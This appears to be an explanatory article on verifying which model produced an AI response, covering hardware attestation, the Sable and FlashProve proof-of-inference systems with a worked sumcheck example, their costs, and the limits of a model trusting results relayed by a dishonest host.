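The lab first encrypts the weights W with a key k and gives the bank the encrypted file C. When the environment starts, the processor measures the software by computing its digest, and the software measures the encrypted weights. The software also makes a key pair and keeps the private key inside the environment. The processor signs both measurements, the lab's random number and the new public key.

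The lab uses the chip maker's certificate to confirm that a genuine chip made the signature. It then compares the measurements with the values it expects and checks the random number to confirm that the statement isn't an old one. It releases the key k only if these checks pass, and encrypts it so that only the protected environment can recover it. A thief who had copied C couldn't decrypt it.

*PAL*M* (2026) applies this approach to generative models on Intel processors. It assumes the attacker controls the host machine, including its disk and the software that manages its virtual machines. The processor produces a report of the measurements, and a separate protected program signs it with a key that never leaves that program. The team used software for analysing security protocols to confirm that an attacker couldn't forge this evidence without breaking the hardware's protections.

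Attestation can also cover individual responses. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), the hardware signs one statement about the model and another about each private input. It then signs a hash of the prompt, the response and the earlier statements, which ties the response to that model and those inputs. A second model can check whether the response leaks private information, and another statement records the result.

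All this depends on the hardware. *TrustMee* (2026), a system for checking attestations, assumes that nobody can make the processor sign false measurements and that the attacker doesn't control the machine doing the checking. The first assumption is weakest when the attacker owns the computer, as a dishonest host does, because the attacker then has physical access to the chip. According to noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference*, the protection NVIDIA declares for its H100 chip doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks.

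The second assumption rules out self-verification, because a model that checks the attestation for its own machine is running the check on the machine in doubt.

### Proofs of inference

The alternative to trusting hardware is a mathematical proof that particular weights produced a response. Such a proof would catch a provider that signs a response as model X while running a cheaper model. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) points out that judging which model was used from the response alone is unreliable, even when the response is good.

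*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents a system that proves every step of a response. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights. For each request, it proves that those weights, the bank's prompt and a random number the bank chose produce exactly that response.

The rounding differences that make quantised files hard to reproduce also make it hard to prove what an ordinary model computed. A tiny difference can change one token, which changes everything after it. Sable therefore converts the model into a version that uses only integers, with a fixed rule for every rounding step. The conversion program gives the same result every time, so anyone can run it on an open model and check the commitment.

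The proof relies on a method called sumcheck, which lets a verifier confirm a huge sum without adding it up. Most of a model's work consists of such sums, because that is how computers multiply matrices. With only four terms, it works like this:

```
g(x, y) = 1 + 2x + 3xy
claim: the values of g where x and y are each 0 or 1 add up to 11

prover sends      g(x, 0) + g(x, 1) = 2 + 7x
verifier checks   2 + 9 = 11, then picks x = 4, which gives 30
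prover sends      g(4, y) = 9 + 12y
verifier checks   9 + 21 = 30, then picks y = 5, which gives 69
verifier checks   g(4, 5) = 69
```

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the total is 12. It can't send 2 + 7x, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 11. It might send 2 + 8x instead, but at x = 4 this gives 34 instead of 30, and the prover has to keep making false claims to support the 34 until the last check exposes it. The prover escapes detection only if the verifier happens to pick a point where the true and false formulas agree. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and Sable picks from about 2^124 values.

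The method saves no work with four terms, but a sum of a million terms needs only 20 rounds. In Sable, the prover commits to the weights and intermediate results beforehand, and the verifier uses those commitments for the last check. The random choices come from hashing the proof so far, so the two sides don't have to exchange messages.

### What Sable's verifier has to trust

A valid Sable proof means what the bank thinks it means only if the bank gets three things right:

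- **The commitment.** The bank needs the correct commitment to the weights and a digest of the model's other fixed numbers. Solberg has a public registry provide these, never the server that makes the proofs. For an open model, anyone can recompute them.
- **The prompt.** The bank has to convert its own text into tokens and see the whole sequence. If the provider secretly adds instructions at the start, the proof is for a different prompt and the bank rejects it. By contrast, *AEX* (2026), a scheme for signed responses, doesn't claim to show that there were no hidden prompts.
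- **The random number.** Models usually pick each token partly at random. The bank's number fixes those choices, so the provider can't run the model repeatedly and send the response it likes best.

A provider could still refuse to answer until the bank sent a random number that produced a convenient response. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals. The proof also covers the rule for when a response stops, so a provider can't cut an answer short to save money.

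### What a proof costs

Sable took 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove a 4,096-token sequence for Qwen2.5-32B, which is 50 times as long as running the integer version of the model. The proof cost about 6.4 cents to generate and was 134.8 mebibytes, and checking it took about 19 seconds on one processor core. Proving a 16,384-token sequence took 398 seconds and cost 28 cents.

The conversion to integers also reduces accuracy somewhat. The integer model chose the same next token as the 16-bit original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. It did nearly as well as the original on tests, scoring 81.8% compared with 83.2% on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, and 88.0% compared with 88.6% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. But the bank would be checking a slightly different model from the one the lab tested.

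Sable is suitable only for models with public weights, because each proof reveals a little about the weights. After about 19,000 proofs, a client could work out all of them. A company with a secret model would need zero-knowledge proofs, which Sable doesn't yet offer.

Anthropic's FlashProve does offer them. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that it works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion weights but uses only about 17 billion for each token.

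| | Sable | FlashProve |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 32.8 billion weights or fewer | 400 billion weights |
| Longest sequence | 16,384 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| What a proof checks | The whole response | One token, by default |
| Are the weights hidden? | No | Yes |
| Size of a proof | 106 to 477 mebibytes | About 19 megabytes |
| Time to check on one core | 19 to 56 seconds | About 21 seconds |

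FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times that of running the model normally, and about 94 times under the heaviest load. Its one-time commitment to the weights takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is secure, but Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the running code match exactly.

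At these prices, the bank wouldn't want a proof for every invoice. It could ask for proofs of a random sample, as long as the model's supplier had committed to each response before learning which ones the bank would check. A supplier that substituted a cheaper model for 10% of requests would have about a 99.5% chance of failing at least one of 50 checks.

### What a model gains if its host relays the result

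Neither method helps a model that depends on a dishonest host for the result. Even FlashProve's smaller proofs would fill about 38 million characters in hexadecimal, so a model would normally have a program check them. The host could then replace the program's answer with its own.

The host could also show the model a genuine proof of a different computation. For example, it might run the real model once, save the proof and give it to an altered copy. A proof about the current response can't exist until the model has finished writing that response, so at best the model would learn about its earlier responses.

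Hardware attestation can do more, because it can restrict what the host does. The lab could release the decryption key only to environments whose software checks the lab's signatures before passing the lab's messages to the model. As long as the hardware isn't compromised, the host can't forge those messages, edit the model's reasoning or replace its weights, so the model can rely on what it reads.

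However, the model can't confirm that it is in such an environment. The lab might train it to expect its weights to run only on approved machines, but a thief who extracted the decrypted weights would have a copy with the same expectation and could show it the same messages.

A host can still influence an agent running in a genuine protected environment. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes a way for outsiders to confirm an agent's outputs when its host is malicious, but it doesn't claim to make the agent independent of the host, which can still withhold messages or manipulate their timing to affect the agent's decisions.

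One suggestion in the LessWrong discussion is to have each message signed by several people who would find it difficult to conspire, and perhaps by other AI systems too. A host would then have to corrupt most of the signers to forge a message, but it could still lie to the model about whether the signatures were valid.

The evidence is more useful to whoever must decide whether to trust the model. For example, before accepting a payment request, the payments company could demand an attestation from the bank's machine and check it on its own computers. If someone had replaced the model's weights, the measurement wouldn't match the expected value, and the company could refuse the payment regardless of the model's output.
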